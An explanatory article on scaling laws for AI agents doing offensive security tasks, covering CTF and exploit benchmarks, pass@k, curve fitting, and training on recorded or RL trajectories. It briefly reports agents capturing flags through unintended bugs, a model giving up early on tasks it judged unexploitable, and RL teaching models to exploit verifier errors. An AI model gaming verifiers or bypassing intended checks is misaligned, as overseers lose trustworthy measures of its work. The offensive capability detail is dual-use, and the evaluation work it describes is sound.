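# Scaling laws for AI agents on cybersecurity tasks: training, environment realism and forecasts of offensive capability

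## What counts as a scaling law for security agents

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates an AI system's performance to the amount of some input, such as training data or computing power (compute). Researchers first fitted these formulas to the general training of language models, where they are accurate enough for developers to predict the results of a large training run from small ones. AI agents are language models that issue commands to a computer, read the results and continue until they finish a task. They now solve many tests of offensive security, the work of finding weaknesses in computer systems and turning them into attacks. This raises the question of whether scaling laws can also predict agents' performance on such tests.

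A useful scaling law for security agents must accurately predict the results of training runs that nobody has done yet, as well as fit the results already in hand. Suppose that an agent solves 30 out of 100 security tasks. Its developer then doubles the number of worked solutions in the training data, doubles the compute used for training by trial and error, or replaces toy practice targets with copies of real software. A useful scaling law would tell the developer before training whether the agent will solve 33 tasks, 45 or 60 after the change.

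### The agent, the harness and the verifier

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on security agents, describes an agent as a model that repeatedly observes the state of its task, reasons about it, and acts through a tool. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It passes the model's commands to a machine, collects the output, controls how much of the record stays in the model's context, and ends the attempt when it reaches a set limit.

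*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) defines the cycle formally. At step t, the model reads its memory m(t) and produces a response that contains an action a(t). The harness executes that action on the environment, which yields a new state s(t) and an observation o(t). The harness then adds the response and the observation to the memory, giving m(t+1) for the next step. The agent's memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, so the agent lost anything older that it had not restated.

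One example is MOTP, a capture-the-flag (CTF) task from a contest. A CTF task is a self-contained security puzzle that a player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag. The target in MOTP is a small login page that asks for several one-time passwords and contains two deliberate mistakes. The agent gets a copy of the page's source files with a dummy flag inside, and network access to a running copy that holds the real one. It lists the files, reads the login code, notices a user name and password left there, and finds a careless comparison in the code that checks the one-time passwords. It then tries its idea on the running copy and submits the string that comes back. The full record of such an attempt, including the agent's reasoning, commands and observations, is called a trajectory.

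A verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, compares the submitted string with the correct flag and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds both mistakes but doesn't retrieve the flag scores 0, the same as an agent that never opened a file. To measure partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into questions. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the one for the flag, but missed the one about which file held the faulty check.

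A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 under four harnesses at about two dollars a task. Success rates ranged only from 7.2% to 9.4%, but the model solved different tasks under different harnesses, and it solved 18.4% of tasks under at least one of them. The effect on the score can be much larger. The overview *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 networks under one harness and 37 under another. If the developer had also changed the model's training, a reader could easily have attributed the improvement to training.

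### From puzzles to networks

Security tests fall into rough levels, and Cybench is at the lowest. It has 40 CTF tasks from four competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided, and none that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the single-skill challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by a security testing company, OpenAI's model averaged 100% in two categories,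 where its predecessor had already reached 94% and 85%. Those categories are close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. The model scored 52% in a third category, evasion.

The next level up is vulnerability reproduction, in which the agent gets a short description of a known bug and must construct an input that triggers it in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks from 188 open-source projects, with a median description of 24 words and a median codebase of more than 1,100 files. The verifier runs the agent's input on the program's versions from before and after the bug was repaired. To succeed, the input must crash the old version but not the repaired one. This check is imperfect because 18 of the historical repairs proved incomplete. When Wang, Shi and colleagues published, the best combinations of agent and model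 succeeded on about 20% of tasks. By June 2026, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%.

Exploit development means using a bug to take control of the target, rather than only to crash it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 instances of this task: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and must read a flag that can be reached only through unauthorised code execution. An AI judge then examines the trajectory to confirm that the agent used the intended bug. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended bug, while GPT-5.5 captured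 210, with 120 through the intended bug. Standard defences were switched off in these main runs. When the successful tasks were repeated with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

The top rung is cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain many attack steps across several machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, with no retries, an agent would finish 19% of its runs; at 98% per step, it would finish 52%. Real agents can retry, so no range follows this arithmetic exactly. Still, a small gain in reliability can barely change scores on single-skill puzzles but greatly raise the completion rate on a range, so a curve fitted on one rung may not hold on the next.

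### One attempt or many

Published scores also differ in how many attempts they allow. The usual notation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's score is the average of this over its tasks. An agent with a 10% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65%. Another agent might have a 20% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest. Its pass@1 is also 10%, but its pass@10 is only 45%.

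The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an open-weight coding model (one that anyone can download and run) 25% on Cybench, but this is a pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it isn't comparable to a one-attempt score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports both one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had an equal chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four, so its failures must have been concentrated in tasks it could hardly solve at all. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it had almost no such tasks.

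Pass@1 and pass@k do not have to rise together, so a scaling law fitted to one can fail for the other. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and most often saw pass@1, or one-attempt accuracy, rise while pass@1024 fell below its level before training.

### Three curves

Write C for the amount of an input, for instance compute, and R(C) for the success rate that results. A power law has the form

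R(C) = A − D / C^B

where A is the ceiling and D and B are positive constants that come out of the fit. Every doubling of C removes the same fraction of the distance that remains to the ceiling. With B = 0.3 that fraction is 19%. This is the classic shape for pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that comes first. Even there a good fit did not settle what to do with it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recalls that Kaplan and colleagues, in 2020, concluded from their power laws that developers should enlarge models faster than datasets, while later work, also with power laws, had the two growing at an equal pace.

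A log-linear law has the form

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C₀)

where R₀ is the success rate at some reference amount C₀. Here every doubling adds the same number of points, for ever. That can be realistic when the measure has no upper limit. The same 2026 study found that the Elo rating of its agents, a measure of relative playing strength borrowed from chess, rose in this way with training compute, and that the line predicted results at up to a hundred times more compute. The agents' average score per episode was not smooth enough to extrapolate. So the choice of measure can decide whether there is a law to find.

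A success rate does have an upper limit, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, takes it into account:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is now the starting rate and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of input at which the agent has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. This shape is easy to mistake for a straight line. Suppose an agent starts at 0%, with a ceiling of 100%, M = 16 units of compute and B = 1. An analyst sees only the results at 8, 16 and 32 units and draws a line through them.

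| Units of compute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Analyst's line | −17% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 117% |

The line fits very well in the middle of the range and is only 3 points off one doubling further out. But it predicts a perfect score at 128 units, which the agent does not reach, and zero at 2 units, where the agent solves one task in nine. An analyst who had seen only the first two results would instead forecast too low. Those results rise by a little over 5 points per doubling, which gives 48% at 256 units, about half the true figure. The odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, double with every doubling of compute from the first column to the last, so the trend is curved only when success is measured as a percentage.

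The same problem occurs in real training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted both a power law and a sigmoid to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The power law predicted that success would level off at 100%, and the sigmoid predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. Leaving out some early measurements lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but didn't change the sigmoid's.

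That result favours the sigmoid, but the choice is still uncertain. Cheng and colleagues fitted sigmoid and log-linear curves to two training runs, and both types of curve explained more than 99% of the variation on average (R² above 0.99). The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the team continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a forecast unless the fitted range already includes the point where the curve starts to flatten.

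In security, the highest achievable score is also unknown. ExploitGym does not have a reference exploit for every task, and some of its bugs may be impossible to exploit, so its maximum may be below 100%.

### Controlled experiments and trends across releases

The run by Khatri and colleagues is a good example of a controlled scaling experiment, which varies one input and holds the rest fixed. They trained one model of 8 billion parameters on one collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems set aside. Every 100 training steps, they measured success on those 1,000, with 16 attempts at each. Because only the amount of training changed, they could attribute the rise in success to it. Their extrapolated curve closely matched the second half of the run.

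Most published evidence on security agents instead compares successive model releases on the same test. AISI reports, for example, that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and that by 2025 they completed tasks that typically require ten years of experience. This is solid evidence that capability rose quickly, but developers can't use it to estimate the effect of doubling any one input, because many inputs change at once between releases. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and those two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each kind of work contributed to the 12-point gain.

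The measurements also vary. The ExploitGym paper reports that GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the instances, while Machine Heart reports 25.95% for the same model on the same benchmark. Differences in time limits, harness or scoring rules could each explain a gap of that size. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 instances where the older Opus 4.6 had solved 15, and its trajectories showed that it often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable. Lower persistence therefore reduced its score, whether or not its skill had changed. Results can also differ between checkpoints (saved versions) of a model with the same name. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before.

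The same pair of releases can suggest different rates of progress on different tests. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores on ExploitBench, another test of exploit development, rose from 78.5% to 100%, a gain of about a quarter. On a version that OpenAI built from bugs from June to August 2026, scores rose from 5.5% to 39.0%, about a sevenfold increase. Part of the difference may come from older bugs appearing in the models' training data, which is why OpenAI built the new version, and part may come from the newer bugs being harder. But the percentage scale alone would produce some of the difference, because scores on the older test could rise by at most 21.5 points.

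Many controlled experiments on security agents vary the test conditions but not the training. CyberGym tested models with and without extended reasoning before acting. With it, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 17.7% to 19.3%. AISI, together with Irregular, plotted success against the token budget, the most text an agent may process in one attempt, and found that larger budgets substantially improved results for both old and new models. Such experiments can support a scaling law for the effort spent on an attempt, but not one for training.

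### What a developer can vary

Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining, and it usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded trajectories, usually successful ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. According to Cheng and colleagues, SFT strengthens only the strategies in the recordings, while RL strengthens any strategy that earns the reward. Verifier errors matter more in RL than in a test, where they only distort the score, because RL teaches the model to exploit them.

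In training, a developer can vary the number and variety of recorded solutions, the compute used for RL, the environments in which the model practises, and the share of training devoted to security. That share may matter less than one would expect. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, was not specifically trained for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general gains. This is Anthropic's interpretation, not an experimental result. The compute used for each attempt is a further input after training.

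Trajectories, GPU-hours and tokens can be counted, so a researcher can double them and plot a curve. Researchers can't do this with environment fidelity, the closeness of a practice environment to the real systems it represents, because it has no unit. They can train the same model in two environments that differ in a stated respect, such as whether the defences are on, but comparing the results gives the size of an effect, not a scaling law. The comparison also needs to account for running time, because realistic targets tend to take longer to run. With the same GPU-hours, the model gets fewer attempts, so a developer who makes the environment more realistic also reduces the amount of practice.

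## Training on recorded solutions to security tasks

Two 2025 studies by a team at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provide the most detailed public measurements of how security agents improve when trained on more recorded solutions. Both used small open-weight models and CTF tasks.

### How recordings become a trained agent

The usual method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A strong model, the teacher, attempts each training task several times. A verifier checks every attempt, and the developer throws away the ones that fail. A second model, the student, then learns to reproduce the rest. It is usually smaller than the teacher. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

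L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ( r(t) | m(t) )

where m(t) is again the agent's memory at step t, r(t) is the teacher's response at that step, and the sum runs over every step of every attempt that the developer kept. The verifier decides only which attempts enter the sum. The student therefore learns nothing from failed attempts, and it copies a pointless command in a successful attempt as faithfully as the decisive one.

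Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a practice environment for this method, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. CTF-Dojo has 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, each in its own container, an isolated software package that runs the same way on any machine. Setting up one challenge can take an expert an hour. The team instead had a language model write the configuration files, which took half a second per challenge on average, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed the automatic checks in all three rounds of building.

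Two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, made twelve attempts at each challenge between them, with at most 40 turns per attempt. Without help, DeepSeek solved 30.4% of the challenges and Qwen3-Coder 23.9%. For 150 challenges, the team found public writeups, in which contestants explain how they solved a task, and added one to the teacher's prompt with the flag removed. This raised DeepSeek's rate to 33.9% and Qwen3-Coder's to 32.5%. The team also changed incidental details such as port numbers and file paths between attempts, which raised the number of challenges Qwen3-Coder solved within four attempts from 169 to 211. Before training, the team deleted the writeups from the records and checked a fifth of the records by hand for traces of the hints.

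This produced 1,006 successful trajectories on 274 challenges. The team kept at most two per challenge and dropped any longer than 32,768 tokens, which left 486. It then trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on these trajectories for two epochs.

In *Cyber-Zero*, the same researchers (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already tried a method that needs no working challenges. They started from 6,188 writeups covering 4,610 challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the contestant, while another read the writeup and made up the output a real machine might have returned. They ran three attempts per writeup and kept 9,464 trajectories after filtering.

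### What the students gained

Both studies tested their student models on the same 323 tasks: 91 from InterCode-CTF (high-school level), 192 from NYU CTF Bench (university level) and all 40 from Cybench. Each model had one attempt per task.

| Student | No security training | 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
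| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The best CTF-Dojo student solved 103 tasks (31.9%), up from 71 for the untrained model. The abstract of the current version of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* gives this gain as 9.9 points, but many accounts give 11.6, as does the abstract on the ICML conference's site. The larger gain uses a lower baseline of 20.3%. The two baselines differ only in the untrained model's InterCode-CTF score, which is 65.9% in one version and 60.0% in the other. Sixty solved tasks are 65.9% of the 91 that could be run and 60.0% of the original 100. The 14B model's two baselines, 60.4% and 55.0%, match 55 solved tasks in the same way. The 11.6-point gain therefore probably comes from a wrong denominator, and 9.9 is the safer figure.

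Larger students scored much higher. With the same 486 trajectories, the 32B student scored 13 points higher than the 8B one, and it also beat the 14B student trained on almost twenty times as many Cyber-Zero trajectories. Scores rose with size in every Qwen3 column, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that performance scales predictably with model size. But the gain from training followed no clear pattern, so a developer couldn't use these results to predict how much a 70B student would gain. From the smallest Qwen3 student to the largest, CTF-Dojo added 5.6, 5.6 and 9.9 points, and Cyber-Zero added 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4. In the older Qwen2.5 family, Cyber-Zero added 6.0 points at 7B, 10.8 at 14B and only 4.6 at 32B.

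The CTF-Dojo study also varied the number of challenges indirectly, by training on one teacher's recordings at a time. DeepSeek had solved 230 challenges and Qwen3-Coder 225, with 181 in common. Adding Qwen3-Coder's recordings to DeepSeek's brought the total to 274 challenges and raised the students' scores by 1.3 points at 8B, 0.9 at 14B and 0.6 at 32B, or four, three and two tasks out of 323.

Cyber-Zero has the more direct experiments. In one, Zhuo and colleagues trained on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the available challenges, with three trajectories per challenge. The 14B student scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF with 10% of the challenges, slightly below the untrained model's 60.4%, and 73.6% with all of them. Gains on Cybench, the hardest of the three tests, were smaller. In the other experiment, they used all the challenges and varied the number of trajectories for each. The 14B student's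 score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 5.7% (11 tasks) with one trajectory per challenge to 9.9% (19 tasks) with three. These headline results don't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy new challenges or more solutions to the old ones, because they come from different tests with very different starting scores.

### A straight line or a logarithm?

Zhuo and colleagues describe the effect of adding recorded CTF-Dojo trajectories as linear, and summaries of the work repeat this. If the effect is linear, every additional hundred trajectories brings the same gain, whereas if it is logarithmic, each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of trajectories.

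The 14B student scored 20.1% with no trajectories, 19.8% with 100 and 25.7% with 486. A straight line between the first and last scores gives 21.3% at 100 trajectories, 1.5 points above the measured score. That gap is about five tasks, which chance could easily explain. The scores don't rule out a linear trend, but they give it little support.

Now fit both shapes to the two trained students. From 100 to 486 trajectories is log₂(4.86) = 2.28 doublings, and the score rose by 5.9 points, so the gain is 2.6 points per doubling. With N for the number of trajectories, the two candidates are

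line: R(N) = 19.8 + 0.0153 (N − 100)

logarithm: R(N) = 19.8 + 2.59 log₂(N / 100)

Both pass exactly through both points, as any curve with two free constants can.

| Trajectories | 0 | 100 | 486 | 972 | 1,944 | 4,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 20.1% | 19.8% | 25.7% | | | |
| Line | 18.3% | 19.8% | 25.7% | 33.1% | 48.0% | 92.6% |
| Logarithm | undefined | 19.8% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.9% | 34.3% |

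With ten times the data, the linear fit predicts that the student would solve nearly all the tasks, while the logarithmic fit predicts about a third, a difference of 58 points. The score with no training data doesn't help much in choosing between them, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the linear fit misses the measured score by less than two points. A sigmoid would be more sensible for a success rate, but it has four constants and there are only three measurements.

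The slope is also uncertain. If the 323 tasks are a random sample of the tasks of interest, each score has a standard error of a little over two points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.5 to 12.3 points, which is consistent with anything from no gain to about 5 points per doubling. Both student models were tested on the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but it would still be much larger than the difference between most plausible curves.

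Cyber-Zero offers a rough check on a larger dataset. Its 9,464 trajectories are 19.5 times as many as CTF-Dojo's 486. At that size, the logarithmic fit predicts a score of 36.8% for the 14B student, and the linear fit predicts 163%. The student scored 29.1%, so the linear fit is useless at this size and even the logarithmic fit is too high. This isn't a clean test, however, because a simulated trajectory may teach less than one recorded on a working target.

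These results also don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The students went through their trajectories twice, in batches of 16, so 100 trajectories meant about 12 updates of the model, 486 meant about 60, and 9,464 meant about 1,180. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows how much repetition can matter outside security. A 7B model that went through 400 worked solutions 128 times scored 12 to 26 points higher on mathematics and science tests than the same model after seeing 51,200 solutions once, although both runs processed 51,200 examples. CTF-Dojo lacks a control student that repeats 100 trajectories until it has had as many updates as the student with 486. If that student also scored about 25%, the apparent data scaling would mostly be an effect of longer training.

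### CyberFactory and the current frontier

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same basic method at a much larger scale in *CyberFactory*. They trained OpenAegis from Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Their recordings cover constructing inputs that trigger real vulnerabilities, repairing vulnerable code, and answering security questions. For the first task, they took bugs from existing collections and public vulnerability records, and accepted a recording only if it passed the same before-and-after check that CyberGym uses.

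The teacher, GLM 5.2, received written guidance on how to analyse a vulnerability, with no solutions to particular tasks. With this guidance, it reproduced 46.5% of the vulnerabilities on CyberGym in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in one-hour attempts without it. OpenAegis's own prompts did not include the guidance, but it learned the procedure from the trajectories. It checked its evidence about once per attempt, which untrained Qwen 3.5 almost never did, and the share of its attempts with five or more submissions fell from 10.4% to 2.0%.

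With an hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym, up from 29.6% for Qwen 3.5 under the same harness. It also beat GLM 5.2 without guidance by 14.8 points. The gain of 28.5 points is well above the largest average gain over the three CTF tests in the 2025 studies, which was 16.7 points. But it can't extend their curves, because the student, the tasks, the number of training passes and the quality of the teacher all changed at once. Yang and colleagues also report only the finished recipe, with no results from smaller datasets for comparison.

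All these students are well behind the best current models. In 2025 a score of 33.4% on the three CTF tests was close to the 37.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model from 2024. On NYU CTF Bench, the best Cyber-Zero student solved 13.5% of the challenges. Wizwand's *SOTA Capture The Flag benchmarks and papers with code*, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 as solving 118 of the 200 (59%), and Anthropic has replaced that model several times since. A better harness may explain some of the gap. On CyberGym, OpenAegis is at least 25 points below the scores that GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 had reached by June 2026. The 2025 results are therefore evidence about how small models respond to recordings at a skill level the best models passed long ago.

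### What the recordings leave out

Recorded solutions exist only for challenges that a teacher model has solved. In CTF-Dojo, the two teachers left 384 of the 658 challenges unsolved. They solved 141 of 228 cryptography challenges but only 20 of 163 in binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program through a flaw in it). As a result, cryptography's share rose from 35% of all challenges to 51% of the solved ones, while binary exploitation's fell from 25% to 7%. More attempts by the same teachers would mostly add examples like those the students had already seen, which is one reason to expect the curve to flatten.

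This limit applies to the recordings, but a student can still outscore its teacher. The 32B CTF-Dojo student scored 31.9%, above both DeepSeek (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). The filter helps to explain this, since the student learns only from the teacher's successful attempts, some of which were aided by a writeup.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested the teacher's influence more directly. It trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to repair vulnerabilities, with either GPT-5.4-mini or the 31B Gemma as teacher. Training the 31B model on its own successful attempts raised its score on SEC-bench, a test of 150 real vulnerabilities, from 58.0% to 64.7%. Training it on GPT-5.4-mini's recordings raised the score to 72.7%, just short of that teacher's 74.0%, and on a second test, in other programming languages, the student did slightly better than the teacher. The smallest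 student, however, did no better with the stronger teacher, scoring 9.3% on SEC-bench with GPT-5.4-mini's recordings and 10.7% with Gemma's, a difference of about two tasks.

Easy tasks also supply more recorded solutions than hard ones. Suppose a teacher makes twelve attempts at each task and succeeds half the time on an easy task and one time in twenty on a hard one. The easy task yields an average of 6 recorded solutions and the hard one 0.6. Keeping at most two per task, as in CTF-Dojo, changes the averages to 2.0 and 0.58, so the easy task still supplies more than three times as many examples. The hard task has a 54% chance of yielding none. Yang and colleagues went further and removed vulnerabilities that models could already trigger by writing an input directly, without a longer investigation.

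Recorded solutions are also biased toward short attempts. Both AWS studies dropped trajectories above 32,768 tokens, and most successful attempts in CTF-Dojo took 5 to 15 turns. CyberFactory raised the limit to 131,072 tokens but still discarded anything longer. The student model therefore sees few examples of the long tasks that a cyber range involves, and adding more short recordings doesn't fix this. CyberFactory partly works around the problem by replacing a nearly full record with a summary and letting the agent continue from there. On tasks with more than 40 tool calls, this raised OpenAegis's success rate from 40.2% to 48.7%.

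Even a recording that passes every filter may be poor training data. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticises CTF-Dojo for accepting any trajectory that reaches the flag, however it got there. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, argues that a trajectory is worth no more than its weakest step, because the student model learns to imitate every response. That seems too strict as a general rule, since student models improved after training on unedited recordings in all of these studies. But weak steps may still make a trajectory less useful, so the number of trajectories seems a crude measure of the amount of training data.

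Writeups are also biased towards successful attempts, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists generating useful records of failure as an open problem. It also warns that training and test tasks often come from the same pool of competitions. The AWS team removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo and excluded the competitions used in the tests from Cyber-Zero's writeups. This addresses direct copying, but Qwen3's pretraining data may still have included material about those competitions.

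Reinforcement learning can use failures as well as successes, but it needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) therefore trained a 4B-parameter model on 2,000 recorded solutions before applying reinforcement learning to the model's own attempts.

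## Reinforcement learning on security tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which a verifier scores, instead of on a teacher's recordings. The rewards are called verifiable when a program computes the score by checking the outcome. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* points out that many security tasks suit this method because checking success is automatic and takes few resources.

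### How a group of attempts changes the model

The main studies below all use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each task, the model makes several separate attempts, and the verifier gives attempt i a reward r(i), in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

a(i) = r(i) − mean(r)

Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise, in simplified form,

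L(θ) = − Σ a(i) log P_θ( attempt i )

where P_θ(attempt i) is the probability the model assigns to the text it wrote during that attempt. Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula, with a weight of 1 for every attempt that the developer kept and 0 for every attempt thrown away. In GRPO a failed attempt has a negative weight, so the model also learns what to avoid. Every step of an attempt gets the same weight, however. Like SFT, basic GRPO reinforces a pointless command in a successful attempt as much as the decisive one.

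Xiaomi's LLM-Core team used groups of 16 attempts to train the models it describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In a group of that size, the advantages are:

| Successes out of 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each success | – | +0.94 | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Advantage of each failure | 0 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.94 | – |

A lone success is strongly reinforced, while a success on a task the model nearly always solves is barely reinforced. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to plan vulnerability reproduction, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives rare successes more relative weight. With 16 attempts, it would raise the advantage of a lone success from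 0.94 to 3.87, but that of each of eight successes only from 0.50 to 1.00.

How often a group is useful depends on the model's success rate p on the task. A group of 16 contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

| Success rate on the task | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with mixed results | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 100% | 56% | 15% |
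| Attempts needed per useful group | 1,008 | 108 | 29 | 16 | 29 | 108 |

This explains why developers usually start with SFT. If recorded solutions raise a model's success rate on a task from 0.1% to 5%, each useful group takes 29 attempts instead of about a thousand. The right half of the table shows that tasks can also become too easy. A task that the model solves half the time is ideal practice, but once training raises its success rate to 99%, the task needs almost seven times as many attempts per useful group. The model therefore needs harder tasks as it improves to keep learning from the same number of attempts. Xiaomi's team drops groups in which all attempts pass or all fail, and runs extra groups to replace them. This keeps each update informative, but the dropped attempts still use compute.

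With partial credit, a model can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some attempts got further than others. Du and colleagues defined eight levels of progress, from nothing useful to full reproduction of the bug, and gave each a number of points up to 12. The last step, from triggering the wrong crash to triggering the right one, adds 4 points, more than any other. But the reward used in training is the logarithm of one plus the points, so the last step adds only 0.37 to the reward, less than the 0.51 for going from locating the vulnerable code to constructing any test input at all. Full reproduction still earns the highest reward, but the logarithm makes the incentive to finish weaker than it would be if the points were used directly.

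### A curve for reinforcement learning compute

Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to runs of this type on mathematics, with RL compute as the input. The ceiling A is then the success rate at which performance would level off if the developer continued indefinitely with the same model, tasks and method. Faults in a test can also lower the ceiling. Three of the 200 CyberGym tasks on which Du and colleagues tested their system appear unsolvable, because even the benchmark's own solutions fail the check, so the highest achievable score is probably 98.5%.

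The midpoint M is the amount of compute that gives half of the total gain, and the exponent B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, or 81 times if B = 1 and 9 times if B = 2.

These constants matter at different stages of a run. A model that starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, reaches 66% after 9,000 GPU-hours. Halving the midpoint with a more efficient method would bring it to 68%, while raising the ceiling to 90% would bring it to 84%. Khatri and colleagues found that many details of a training method, such as how it averages the loss, mostly affect efficiency and hardly move the ceiling. A method with a lower ceiling can therefore look better in a short run, unless the developer fits the curve and compares ceilings.

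No published study appears to have fitted this sigmoid to RL on security tasks. The closest results come from other fields, such as the log-linear gains on mathematics and coding that Microsoft AI (2026) describes for MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of training steps. Some of the data for a security fit may already be public, because Xiaomi livestreamed the training of its MiMo-V2.6 models. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026), the dashboard displayed reward curves, the number of attempts and the running cost of compute.

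### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

MiMo-V2.6 comes in two sizes. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Pro, at its release in September 2026, scored higher than any other open-weight model on a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Each training step included 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in total, and used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. For Pro, 43.8% of the cost went to running the attempts, 43.5% to updating the model, and 12.7% to an AI grader that compared solutions to coding tasks.

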